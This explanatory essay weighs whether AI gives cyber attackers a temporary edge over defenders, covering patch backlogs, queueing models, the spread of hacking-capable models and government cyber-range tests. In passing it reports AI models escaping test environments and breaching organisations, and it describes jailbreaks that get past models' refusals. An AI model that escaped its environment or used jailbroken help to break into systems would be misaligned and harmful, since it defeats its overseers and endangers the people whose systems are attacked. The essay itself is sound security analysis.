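# Will AI give cyber attackers a temporary advantage? The transition and what may follow it

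## The hypothesis of a dangerous transition

Many security researchers, AI companies and government agencies expect artificial intelligence to make computers less safe at first and safer in the long run. They reason that attackers can act faster than defenders. An attacker who obtains an AI model that finds weaknesses in software can use it the same day. A defender with the same model can find the same weaknesses, but somebody then has to write a fix for each one, test it and install it on every affected machine, and some machines are too old to update. Until that work is finished, attackers may have more ways in than before.

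### One flaw from discovery to removal

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files or crashing a server. An exploit is a working method or program for attacking through a vulnerability. For many vulnerabilities, no one ever develops an exploit, because turning a flaw into a reliable attack can be much harder than finding it.

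One example is a flaw in FFmpeg, a free video-processing library that nearly every major video service relies on. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, traces the flaw to 2003, when a programmer added support for the H.264 video format. Each frame of an H.264 video is divided into one or more slices, and while decoding it FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, 65,535 means "no slice here yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this did no harm until a reworking of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anyone who builds a frame with 65,536 slices can give a real slice the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats empty entries in the table as part of that slice, writes outside its own memory and crashes.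 Human reviewers and automatic testing tools missed the vulnerability for 16 years, until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An honest finder reports it to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, who for open-source code is often an unpaid volunteer. The maintainer checks the report, writes a patch (an update that removes the vulnerability) and releases it. Usually the flaw also gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For instance, CVE-2026-4747 is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could let a stranger on the internet take complete control of certain servers. Mythos Preview also found this flaw and wrote the exploit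 for it.

After a patch is published, the flaw remains on every machine whose owner has not installed it. It is then called an N-day, a vulnerability that is public but still present. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways worse than zero-days, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. Releasing a patch therefore puts users at greater risk until they install it. This takes longer for a library like FFmpeg, because the makers of other products that contain a copy must ship their own updates. Security teams call the whole process, from learning of a vulnerability to removing it from running systems, remediation. The flaws still awaiting remediation form the backlog.

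Attackers use only some catalogued flaws. Those with evidence of use in real attacks are called known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep a list of them. Listings can come late. According to Karpf's *The Monks and the Machine*, CISA added Cisco firewall products to its list in September 2025 and gave federal agencies one day to patch, but the attackers had been inside Cisco devices since at least 2024.

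### The window and the steady state

The transitional window is the period in which attackers can use a new capability and defenders have not yet fully adapted to it. The steady state is the balance that would hold once both sides had fully adapted to a given level of capability. Attackers can have the advantage in one and not in the other.

Suppose a company runs software with 120 flaws that nobody knows about. Attackers discover one a month, and the company needs a month to remove it, so at almost any moment there is one way in. On 1 January, both sides get a model that finds all 120 at once. The company can test and install ten patches a month, so attackers have 120 ways in at first, 60 at the start of July and none by the following January. From then on, the company runs the model over new code before using it. One flaw a year slips through and stays open for a month, so attackers have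 a way in for one month a year instead of nearly all year.

Small changes to the case matter a great deal. If the company had a six-month head start with the model, the attackers would have 60 open flaws to exploit instead of 120. If a stronger model exposed another 120 flaws every July, the company would never clear its backlog or reach the steady state.

### Who has stated the hypothesis

Anthropic gave the hypothesis its best-known form on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public. In one test that explains this caution, Carlini and colleagues had the model attack flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already patched. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181, though against a test version of Firefox that lacked some of the browser's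 outer defences.

The researchers wrote that defence will dominate in the long run, but that the transitional period "will be fraught". Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software random input until something crashes. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but open-source projects now depend on them for protection. The researchers wrote that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies are careless about releasing such models. For this reason, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model first to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

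In May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that AI in skilled hands can exploit "technical debt", the outdated and insecure code that organisations have left in place for decades. Computer Weekly quoted Whitehouse as expecting a "forced correction" across all types of software, and The Record quoted the advice to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as many old flaws are discovered in quick succession. Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming* quotes Whitehouse's caveat that technology its maker no longer supports cannot receive updates. In the invented case above, patching would never clear flaws in such equipment from the backlog.

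A month later, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand) warned that leading models could outpace current security practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Crellin (2026) noted in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that the letter appeared after AI models had escaped test environments and breached several organisations. The signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common and more sophisticated "in the coming months", with hospitals and water treatment plants among the targets. Besides unpatched software, they listed weak logins, wrong settings and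 users with more permissions than they need, weaknesses that a software patch alone would not fix.

The press summarized the letter's message as a "narrowing window", as in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026). The signatories' published text uses "limited window" and "defenders' window". They meant the defenders' head start, the months in which defenders can use strong models before attackers have equally good ones. When that head start ends, the transitional window opens, and attackers can exploit whatever defenders have not yet fixed.

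### Commercial interest and Schneier's criticism

OpenAI's list of signatories includes AI developers and many security vendors, such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. These companies sell the kinds of products that the letter promotes when it calls for more spending on defence and wider use of defensive AI, which is a reason to discount the letter's urgent tone somewhat. But Citi, Visa and General Motors, which mainly buy security products, also signed, and the NCSC and the Five Eyes agencies do not sell AI models.

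The security technologist Bruce Schneier has criticized how Anthropic presented its case, calling the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), which he wrote with David Lie, argues that Anthropic showed the public a "highlight reel" without disclosing how often the model raises false alarms. Anthropic did report that outside contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports, but these had already been selected for human review.

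Anthropic partly answers this objection. An automatic tool can confirm whether a memory error like the one in FFmpeg really occurs, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in that project. The objection still holds for errors of logic, such as a login page that a visitor can bypass, because no comparable check exists for them.

Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure get defended first. By June, Anthropic had reported many flaws and very few patches. Schneier (2026) protested in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company still withheld the details and asked to be trusted.

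None of this is a rejection of the hypothesis. Schneier wrote in April that the people panicking were "correct about the problem", whatever the exact date. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper, public models. That weakens Anthropic's claim to have something unique, but it also suggests that no single company can keep a long head start by holding back a model. Schneier drew a more reassuring inference for the present. An AI can find a flaw to fix it more easily than it can find the flaw and build an exploit, so defenders currently have an advantage, though it is likely to shrink.

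Schneier had published a version of the hypothesis five days before Anthropic's announcement. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier expected AI to favour defenders of new software, whose makers can find and patch flaws during development. He did not expect the same for old software, because much of it has no security team and some of it cannot accept patches. He wrote that attackers will still have time to exploit flaws before they are fixed if AI fails to speed up the writing, testing and installing of updates.

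### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, each of which could be true or false without the others:

1. Attackers gain from AI before defenders do.
2. The reason is that defenders are slow to deploy fixes and replace old equipment.
3. The window closes.
4. What follows favours defence more than the situation before AI did.

Attackers may also gain an early advantage against less famous software. A forum essay, *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, argues that some systems have been safe only because nobody bothered to attack them, and that they will lose this protection once attacks are automatic and cheap. However, defenders have a head start, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes another difficulty for attackers. An attacker may need only one serious flaw while a defender must fix them all, but most attacks take several steps, and the attacker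 can be caught at each one.

Slow deployment is the usual explanation, but there are others. Schneier doubts that AI will fix vulnerabilities as easily as it finds them, because a dependable fix requires testing and an understanding of the whole system. If he is right, the delay would begin with the maintainers, before customers had an update to install. Hospitals and power companies may also hesitate to use AI security tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, a constraint that attackers do not share. These explanations call for different remedies. Automatic updates, for example, would do little to help a maintainer who has more bug reports than they can handle.

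The window will close only if fixes come faster than discoveries, including the discoveries that each stronger model brings, and Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to think progress would level off with Mythos Preview. It may close within months for web browsers but only after many years for the controls of a chemical plant. Even then, the new stable balance could be worse for defenders than the old one, for example if AI coding assistants keep adding new flaws or attackers turn to deceiving people instead of breaking software. One can therefore accept the NCSC's patch wave and still reject Anthropic's optimism about what follows it.

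### What remains unsettled

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, leaves open whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more and whether it has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. By then there was strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI. Its effect is hard to isolate, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. Data theft had grown, but AI's contribution appeared limited and probably secondary to other factors. Attackers were also developing exploits for vulnerabilities faster, and AI seemed to contribute to this without being the main cause. According to the report, how the balance develops depends partly on choices still to be made about access to models, research funding and deployment standards.

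Some of that assessment predates the events that made the hypothesis prominent. As of February, AI had done 80–90% of the work in the most automated intrusion on record, and nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. That picture of what AI can do alone is now outdated, because escaped models carried out breaches before the August letter. In October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described an unusually high number of serious flaws and incidents in *AISN #84*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. They attributed the rise to AI, and some experts called it "Black October". Such a month is consistent with both the opening of a window of attacker advantage and the early part of a patch wave, in which defenders find old flaws in bulk. Telling the two apart requires figures for how many of those flaws attackers used and how quickly owners removed them.

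## How a backlog of unfixed flaws opens and closes the window

The width of the window depends on how many flaws are unfixed at once and how likely attackers are to exploit each one before somebody patches it. Simple arithmetic shows how these two quantities behave. Two of the more detailed models that researchers published in 2026 seem to give conflicting results for what happens when AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor.

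### The race over one flaw

Suppose attackers take 60 days on average to exploit a flaw, and the defender takes 30 days on average to patch it. Suppose also that each side's daily chance of success stays the same however long it has been working. The rate of each event is then one divided by its average time, so the exploitation rate is e = 1/60 per day and the patching rate is p = 1/30 per day.

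The probability that neither has happened by day t is exp(−(e + p)t). Multiplying this by e gives the chance that exploitation comes first at that moment, and adding up over all moments gives

e / (e + p) = (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/30) = 1/3.

If AI makes the attackers four times as fast and the defender stays the same, the attackers' chance of winning the race rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If both become four times as fast, the chance is 1/3 again, and the race lasts 5 days on average instead of 20. Equal acceleration therefore does not change the odds for each flaw, but a defender who loses a third of the races will lose four times as many if flaws also turn up four times as often.

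The average patching time can hide large differences between flaws. Suppose the defender patches nine flaws out of ten in 10 days and the tenth in 210 days. The average is still 30 days, but attackers now win about 15% of the races over the quick flaws and 97% over the slow ones. The slow tenth accounts for roughly two-fifths of the flaws they exploit.

A flaw in popular software also exists on thousands of machines, which are patched at different times. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, combined older data on patches and exploits to estimate how many machines remain exposed over time. They looked at the roughly 22% of flaws that became public before a patch existed, and assumed that half of the affected machines install a patch within about 100 days. The share of machines open to a working exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year.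 Removing the time needed to write the patch hardly changed these results, because installation took so much longer. Installing patches five times faster helped far more, even if attackers could write exploits instantly. The data predate today's AI models, so the comparison between writing and installing patches is more useful now than the exact timings.

### How the backlog grows and clears

Time spent fixing one flaw is also time not spent fixing another. Imagine an organisation that finds 100 flaws a month and fixes them all. Then it gets an AI tool, and from then on it finds 300 a month. Its capacity, the number of flaws it can fix in a month, starts at 100 and grows by 10% a month as it hires people and automates its testing. Attackers have a similar tool, so they can find the same flaws.

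After t months, capacity is 100 × 1.1^t flaws a month. The backlog is everything found so far minus everything fixed so far:

B(t) = 300t − 100 × (1.1^t − 1) / ln 1.1

| Months after the jump | Capacity per month | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 133 | 550 |
| 6 | 177 | 990 |
| 9 | 236 | 1,280 |
| 11.5 | 300 | 1,360 |
| 15 | 418 | 1,170 |
| 18 | 556 | 620 |
| 20 | 673 | 0 |

The backlog grows until capacity matches discovery at 300, which takes ln 3 / ln 1.1, or about 11.5 months. The number of open flaws peaks that month, though a manager might well report it as a success because the organisation is finally fixing flaws as fast as it finds them. Clearing the backlog takes another eight and a half months. If attackers exploit every open flaw at the same constant rate, 44% of their attacks come after capacity has caught up with discovery.

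The queue also makes attackers more likely to exploit each flaw before the organisation fixes it. If the organisation fixes flaws in the order it found them, those found around month seven wait the longest, about four and a half months. Attackers who need 60 days on average would exploit about 90% of them during that wait, compared with a third when the organisation needed 30 days per flaw.

Starting capacity matters a great deal. If the organisation could fix 200 flaws a month when discovery jumped, and its capacity then grew at the same rate as before, the backlog would peak at about 230 and clear after eight months. An organisation that used a seven-month head start to expand would have a capacity of nearly 200 a month. If capacity instead started at 100 a month and grew by 5% a month, the backlog would peak at about 2,660 and take 39 months to clear.

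For some defenders, even 5% may be optimistic. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI can very quickly increase the number of reports to open-source projects, while the maintainers' funding and their capacity to check reports and release fixes do not automatically increase too. Maintainers must also spend time on low-quality reports. If capacity never reached 300, the backlog would keep growing.

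### Where new flaws come from, and how attacks spread

The example assumes that the supply of flaws never runs down. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, June 2026) replaces this assumption with a pool of undiscovered flaws. The pool grows as programmers write new code or change settings, and shrinks when somebody finds a flaw or unknowingly removes one by retiring old code. The rate of discovery is proportional to the size of the pool, multiplied by a factor for AI.

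In an invented example, there are 10,000 undiscovered flaws, programmers add 100 a month, and testers find 1% of the pool a month, also 100. A tool that triples that rate to 3% finds 300 flaws a month at first, but discoveries fall as the pool shrinks, to 200 a month after about 23 months and eventually to 100. If the capacity to fix flaws grows by 10% a month, as before, the backlog peaks at about 1,060 and clears after 17 months. Better tools therefore cause a temporary surge in discoveries, but the long-run workload depends on how many flaws programmers add.

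Faghani also describes two ways in which overload makes each flaw more dangerous. One concerns triage, the work of deciding which reports are genuine and which to fix first. When reports exceed a team's triage capacity, Faghani divides the team's exposure by a quality score,

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1)),

where L is the number of reports divided by the number the team can handle, and γ sets how badly overload hurts. With γ = 1, a team that receives twice as many reports as it can handle has a score of 1/2, so its exposure doubles. The other is the time for which a flaw is both unpatched and exploitable. If a fix takes 60 days and an exploit 40, the flaw is exposed for 20 days. If AI makes exploit writing four times faster, it is exposed for 50.

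In the model, attacks can also pass from one system to another, for instance through a shared administrator password. As in an epidemic, there is a threshold, and an attack spreads on its own if κρ(M) is greater than δ. Here M is a table of how easily an attack passes between each pair of systems, and ρ(M) is its largest eigenvalue, which summarizes the table in one number. The overall strength of spread is κ, and δ is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. Unfixed flaws raise the entries in M, while segmentation, which means putting barriers between parts of a network, lowers them. A growing backlog can therefore push a network over the threshold even if nobody adds a new connection. This result holds only if the backlog changes slowly compared with the attack.

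Faghani tested the model on synthetic networks of 260 systems, with no data from a real organisation. In one test, flaws were discovered at eight times the normal rate in a network built around a few hubs. Doubling remediation capacity left 66% of systems compromised, weighted by importance. Cutting the strength of spread by 60% left 83% compromised, and doing both left 62%. These figures contradict Faghani's conclusion that segmentation can work better than faster remediation in such networks. The simulated conditions were also very harsh. Even with doubled capacity, attackers held a fifth of the network, again weighted by importance, within about two and a half of the simulation's 70 time steps. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the danger a real company faces, though the mechanisms are plausible.

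### When AI speeds up both sides equally

In April 2026 Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled open flaws as a queue. In their example, five flaws arrive per unit of time and defenders can patch 2.5. Attackers exploit each open flaw at a rate of 0.025, so they have more success when more flaws are open. A flaw leaves the queue when either side gets to it. The number of open flaws, N, settles where arrivals equal departures:

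5 = 2.5 + 0.025N, so N = 100.

If AI multiplies every rate by four, the balance becomes 20 = 10 + 0.1N, so the steady state is still N = 100, but four times as many attacks succeed each month. Yun and colleagues calculated a rise from 2.06 exploited flaws per unit of time to 8.24. The increase in this example is exactly proportional, although their introduction describes the increase under equal acceleration as faster than proportional.

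If defenders do not use AI, the backlog levels off when 20 = 2.5 + 0.1N, at 175 open flaws. Attackers then exploit 17.5 flaws per unit of time, seven times as many as before. Yun and colleagues give 13.23, about six times their starting figure. Their exploitation rates are lower than their assumptions allow, because in the starting case five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, which leaves at least 2.5 for attackers. The comparison between the cases still holds.

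An exploited flaw usually remains until someone patches it. In the example, it disappears once exploited, so attackers help keep the backlog short. If exploited flaws remained, then with five arrivals and 2.5 patches the backlog would grow forever and there would be no steady state.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more alarming result in October. Two of its four authors had also worked on the April model, but this one counts every attack on a flaw before the flaw is removed, and lets attackers attract other attackers. Each attacker working on a flaw draws in new ones at rate λ, then exploits the flaw and leaves at rate θ. The expected number of attackers therefore grows exponentially at rate λ − θ.

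Defenders have to find a flaw and then patch it, and either step can delay them. The relevant patching speed is their spare capacity, the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. Cosandal and colleagues proved that the expected number of attacks per flaw is finite only if attacker growth is slower than both discovery and this spare capacity.

In the starting case, attacker growth is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. This is below both the discovery rate of 0.25 and the spare patching capacity of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.20, so the condition holds, and each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. AI then doubles the rate of attracting new attackers, the discovery rate and total patching capacity. Spare patching capacity rises sixfold to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. This exceeds the new discovery rate of 0.50, so the condition no longer holds.

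The average number of attacks is now infinite because the expected number of attackers grows as exp(0.55t), while the chance that defenders have still not found the flaw shrinks only as exp(−0.50t). Each flaw is attacked a finite number of times, but a few go unnoticed by defenders for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no upper limit. This effect does not show up in the odds of who finds the flaw first. Attackers find it before defenders with probability 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25), or 62%, and doubling both rates leaves that unchanged.

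The two papers differ because Yun and colleagues multiplied every rate, while Cosandal and colleagues held fixed the arrival rate of new flaws and θ, the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on. Attacker growth is the difference between λ and θ, so doubling only λ made it almost four times as large. The first two rows of the table below give their results, and the other two apply their formula to different choices.

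| What AI doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching capacity | Average attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attraction of attackers, discovery, patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
| The same, plus θ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Every rate, including arrival of flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

If AI also doubles θ, equal acceleration makes the defenders much safer than they were at the start. The alarming result therefore depends on AI bringing attackers to a flaw faster without helping each of them exploit it faster. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a case the paper cites, a 2026 campaign in which hundreds of AI agents developed and ran exploits against PaperCut print-management software and first took control of a real server in under four hours. But θ sets both how fast attackers exploit a flaw and how soon they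 leave it. Attackers who have automated their work may stay with a productive flaw instead of moving on, and the model cannot represent someone who attacks faster and also stays longer.

Exponential growth cannot continue forever either, since the supply of attackers and targets is limited. The same paper includes a version in which interest in a flaw fades with time, and the average then always stays finite. I put more weight on its other finding, that the slower of the two defensive steps, finding flaws and patching them, sets the limit. For a fixed total budget, defenders do best when discovery and spare patching capacity are equal. In the second row of the table, hiring more people to write patches would not make the average finite again, because the defenders are not finding flaws fast enough. In the backlog example, they find flaws faster than they can fix them.

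The meaning of "equal acceleration" therefore depends on which steps AI speeds up. In the first race, the defender's 30 days might consist of 10 for writing the patch and 20 for installing it. If AI makes exploitation and patch writing four times faster but doesn't speed up installation, attackers need 15 days and the defender needs 22.5. The chance that exploitation comes first then rises from about a third to about 60%, although both sides have the same tool.

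### Queues in real organisations

A queue has a stable backlog only if people complete work faster than it arrives. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, August 2026) estimated how often this holds in the public issue trackers of two large open-source organisations, Apache and Mozilla. About 94% of new Apache issues, and nearly all of Mozilla's, joined queues in which work was arriving at least as fast as people completed it. These trackers contain bugs of every kind, so the figures do not measure security backlogs directly, but they suggest that many projects had no spare capacity to absorb a surge. The organisation in the backlog example, by contrast, began with its work up to date.

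The flaws in a growing backlog may not all be equally dangerous. If only 30 of the 300 flaws found each month are serious, and the organisation can recognize and fix those first, its starting capacity of 100 is enough to prevent a backlog of serious flaws. But in Apache's projects, priority labels were no better than chance at predicting how quickly issues were resolved. Stucke replayed the records with the same total capacity but the most severe items handled first. Critical items then spent an estimated 227 fewer days in Apache's queues and 59 fewer in Mozilla's.

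Reserving some staff for critical work can also help, but reserving slightly too few makes delays longer. Critical Apache issues took 265 days on average. In Stucke's model, the average falls to 137.5 days if 25.4% of capacity is reserved for them, but rises to 640 days if only 19.7% is. At the lower level, the reserved staff would be busy 90% of the time, and each long job would hold up those behind it. No project has tried these reservations, and the replay assumes people can switch freely between tasks in the same project.

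Moving engineers between projects is hard because those with time to spare may not know the code. At Qt, which makes a software development framework, projects could handle only 12.8% of critical issues if each relied on a quarter of its own capacity. Borrowing people who had worked on related projects raised this to 98.1%. At MariaDB, a database maker, borrowing made no difference because the potential helpers were overloaded too. The total number of engineers is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly a backlog will clear.

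Capacity does not grow along a smooth curve either. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026), a companion to the April model, presents a method for inferring staff numbers and capacity from the dates on which tickets open and close. When the researchers checked it against a logistics company's staffing records for three periods between 2019 and 2025, its estimates of staff numbers were within 8%. Its estimates of daily output were within 10% in two periods but about 39% too high in the third, a short transition. The company's actual output fell from 33 tickets a day to 15, while its staff shrank much less, from about 120 to 103. Fewer tickets were arriving by then, so the low output does not prove low capacity. For the same reason, it is generally hard to measure how much a team could do in a surge that has not happened yet.

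In 2025 the same company installed more sensitive detection software, and its ticket level rose from around 100 towards 500, a jump similar to the one in the backlog example. Etcibasi and colleagues left this surge out of the period they fitted, so their results do not show how capacity responded.

Yun and colleagues had better records for open-source software, covering more than 4,000 security flaws that Google's automated testing service found between 2016 and 2024. Patching times had a heavy tail, meaning that very long delays were much more common than they would be if an unpatched flaw had the same chance of being fixed each day, as in the simple race. As a result, an unusually large backlog tends to persist. In a simulation based on these records, shifting effort to times when the backlog was large, without increasing the total, cut the average backlog by 45%, from 268 flaws to 147.

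Those records contain no attacks, however, so they can help estimate p but not e. Estimating both for the same flaws is hard because public records rarely date both the attack and the patch. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found evidence of when a patch appeared for only 15.7% of 3,758 exploited flaws.

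## How quickly attackers gain the new capability

New hacking capabilities take time to spread from leading AI laboratories to attackers. In 2026 the most capable hacking models went first to selected defenders, then to the public with safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed some months behind, and their arrival largely ends the defenders' head start.

### From restricted release to criminal tools

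Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Many of the launch partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a similar model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. OpenAI put strict limits on the public version and offered a more permissive one to vetted defenders.

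In June Anthropic released a model of the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards block "dual-use" security work, which could serve either attack or defence. On 21 August the company widened defenders' access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches, but could not give it their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access poses the greatest danger, because it lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

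Safeguards on a public model do not stop everyone. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model in September, with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for help with hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can try many times, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

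The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users or withdraw access. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August, and its competitor Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Users can remove the safety controls from such models, and some models have few to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

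Criminals also need software that turns a model into a working attack tool. Some have adapted frameworks that security professionals built for testing their clients' defences. On 24 November the NCSC said that attackers were combining these frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The agency observed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

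### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out a whole attack without human help. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to explore and take over. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical processes.

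| Results published (2026) | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
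| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy targets because the models started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the newer version's results a month later, and the test conditions were the same.

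Zero Energy was much harder. It simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in, so the models had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

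Several conditions still favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform the same way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automatic security controls but no team responding to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, like an attacker who already had a foothold but no passwords. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the models could break in from outside or avoid detection.

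AI models did less well against other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". Even so, in AISI's tests, models went in eight months from occasional success against a weak network to consistent success against a hardened one.

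### How long the head start lasts

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It scored models on an index of hacking ability, the Cyber ECI, and measured how much earlier the best closed models had reached the score of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

In July, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two ends of the July estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a cyber range with many steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the second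 comparison less weight because it draws on few ranges. But real attacks also involve many steps, so the short tasks may make open-weight models look closer than they are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in its own tests, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

If Epoch's lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early October and early November. An equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would follow in March or April 2027. These dates are rough, and AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

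The head start is also shorter for defenders who get access late. An organisation in Project Glasswing would have had the full six or seven months, while one that waited for Anthropic's wider release on 21 August would have had about 7 to 11 weeks.

A few months make a large difference to the backlog. In the earlier example, a seven-month head start cuts the peak from 1,360 flaws to about 250, but a four-month one cuts it only to about 650.

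Some attackers will not wait for open weights, because they can jailbreak a public model or buy access from an illegal reseller. A state may also be able to develop a strong model of its own. Epoch's figure is therefore a better estimate of the time until almost any attacker can have the capability than of the time until the first one does.

### How a patch helps attackers

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, but few people used to have the expertise to do this, so defenders had some time to install the update. Anthropic tested how much of that protection remained by giving Mythos Preview recent patches for Firefox and Windows. The researchers chose flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so the model could not recall them.

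Anthropic's Mythos model built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, even though Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. It first demonstrated a Windows flaw after 31 minutes, and the slowest full exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). More than half of the patches yielded no working exploit, but an attacker needs only one that suits the target.

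By the end of October, an open-weight model could do similar work. Firefox is open-source, so a fix can be visible in its public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes that had not yet reached users, and it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Users could not have protected themselves from these exploits by updating promptly.

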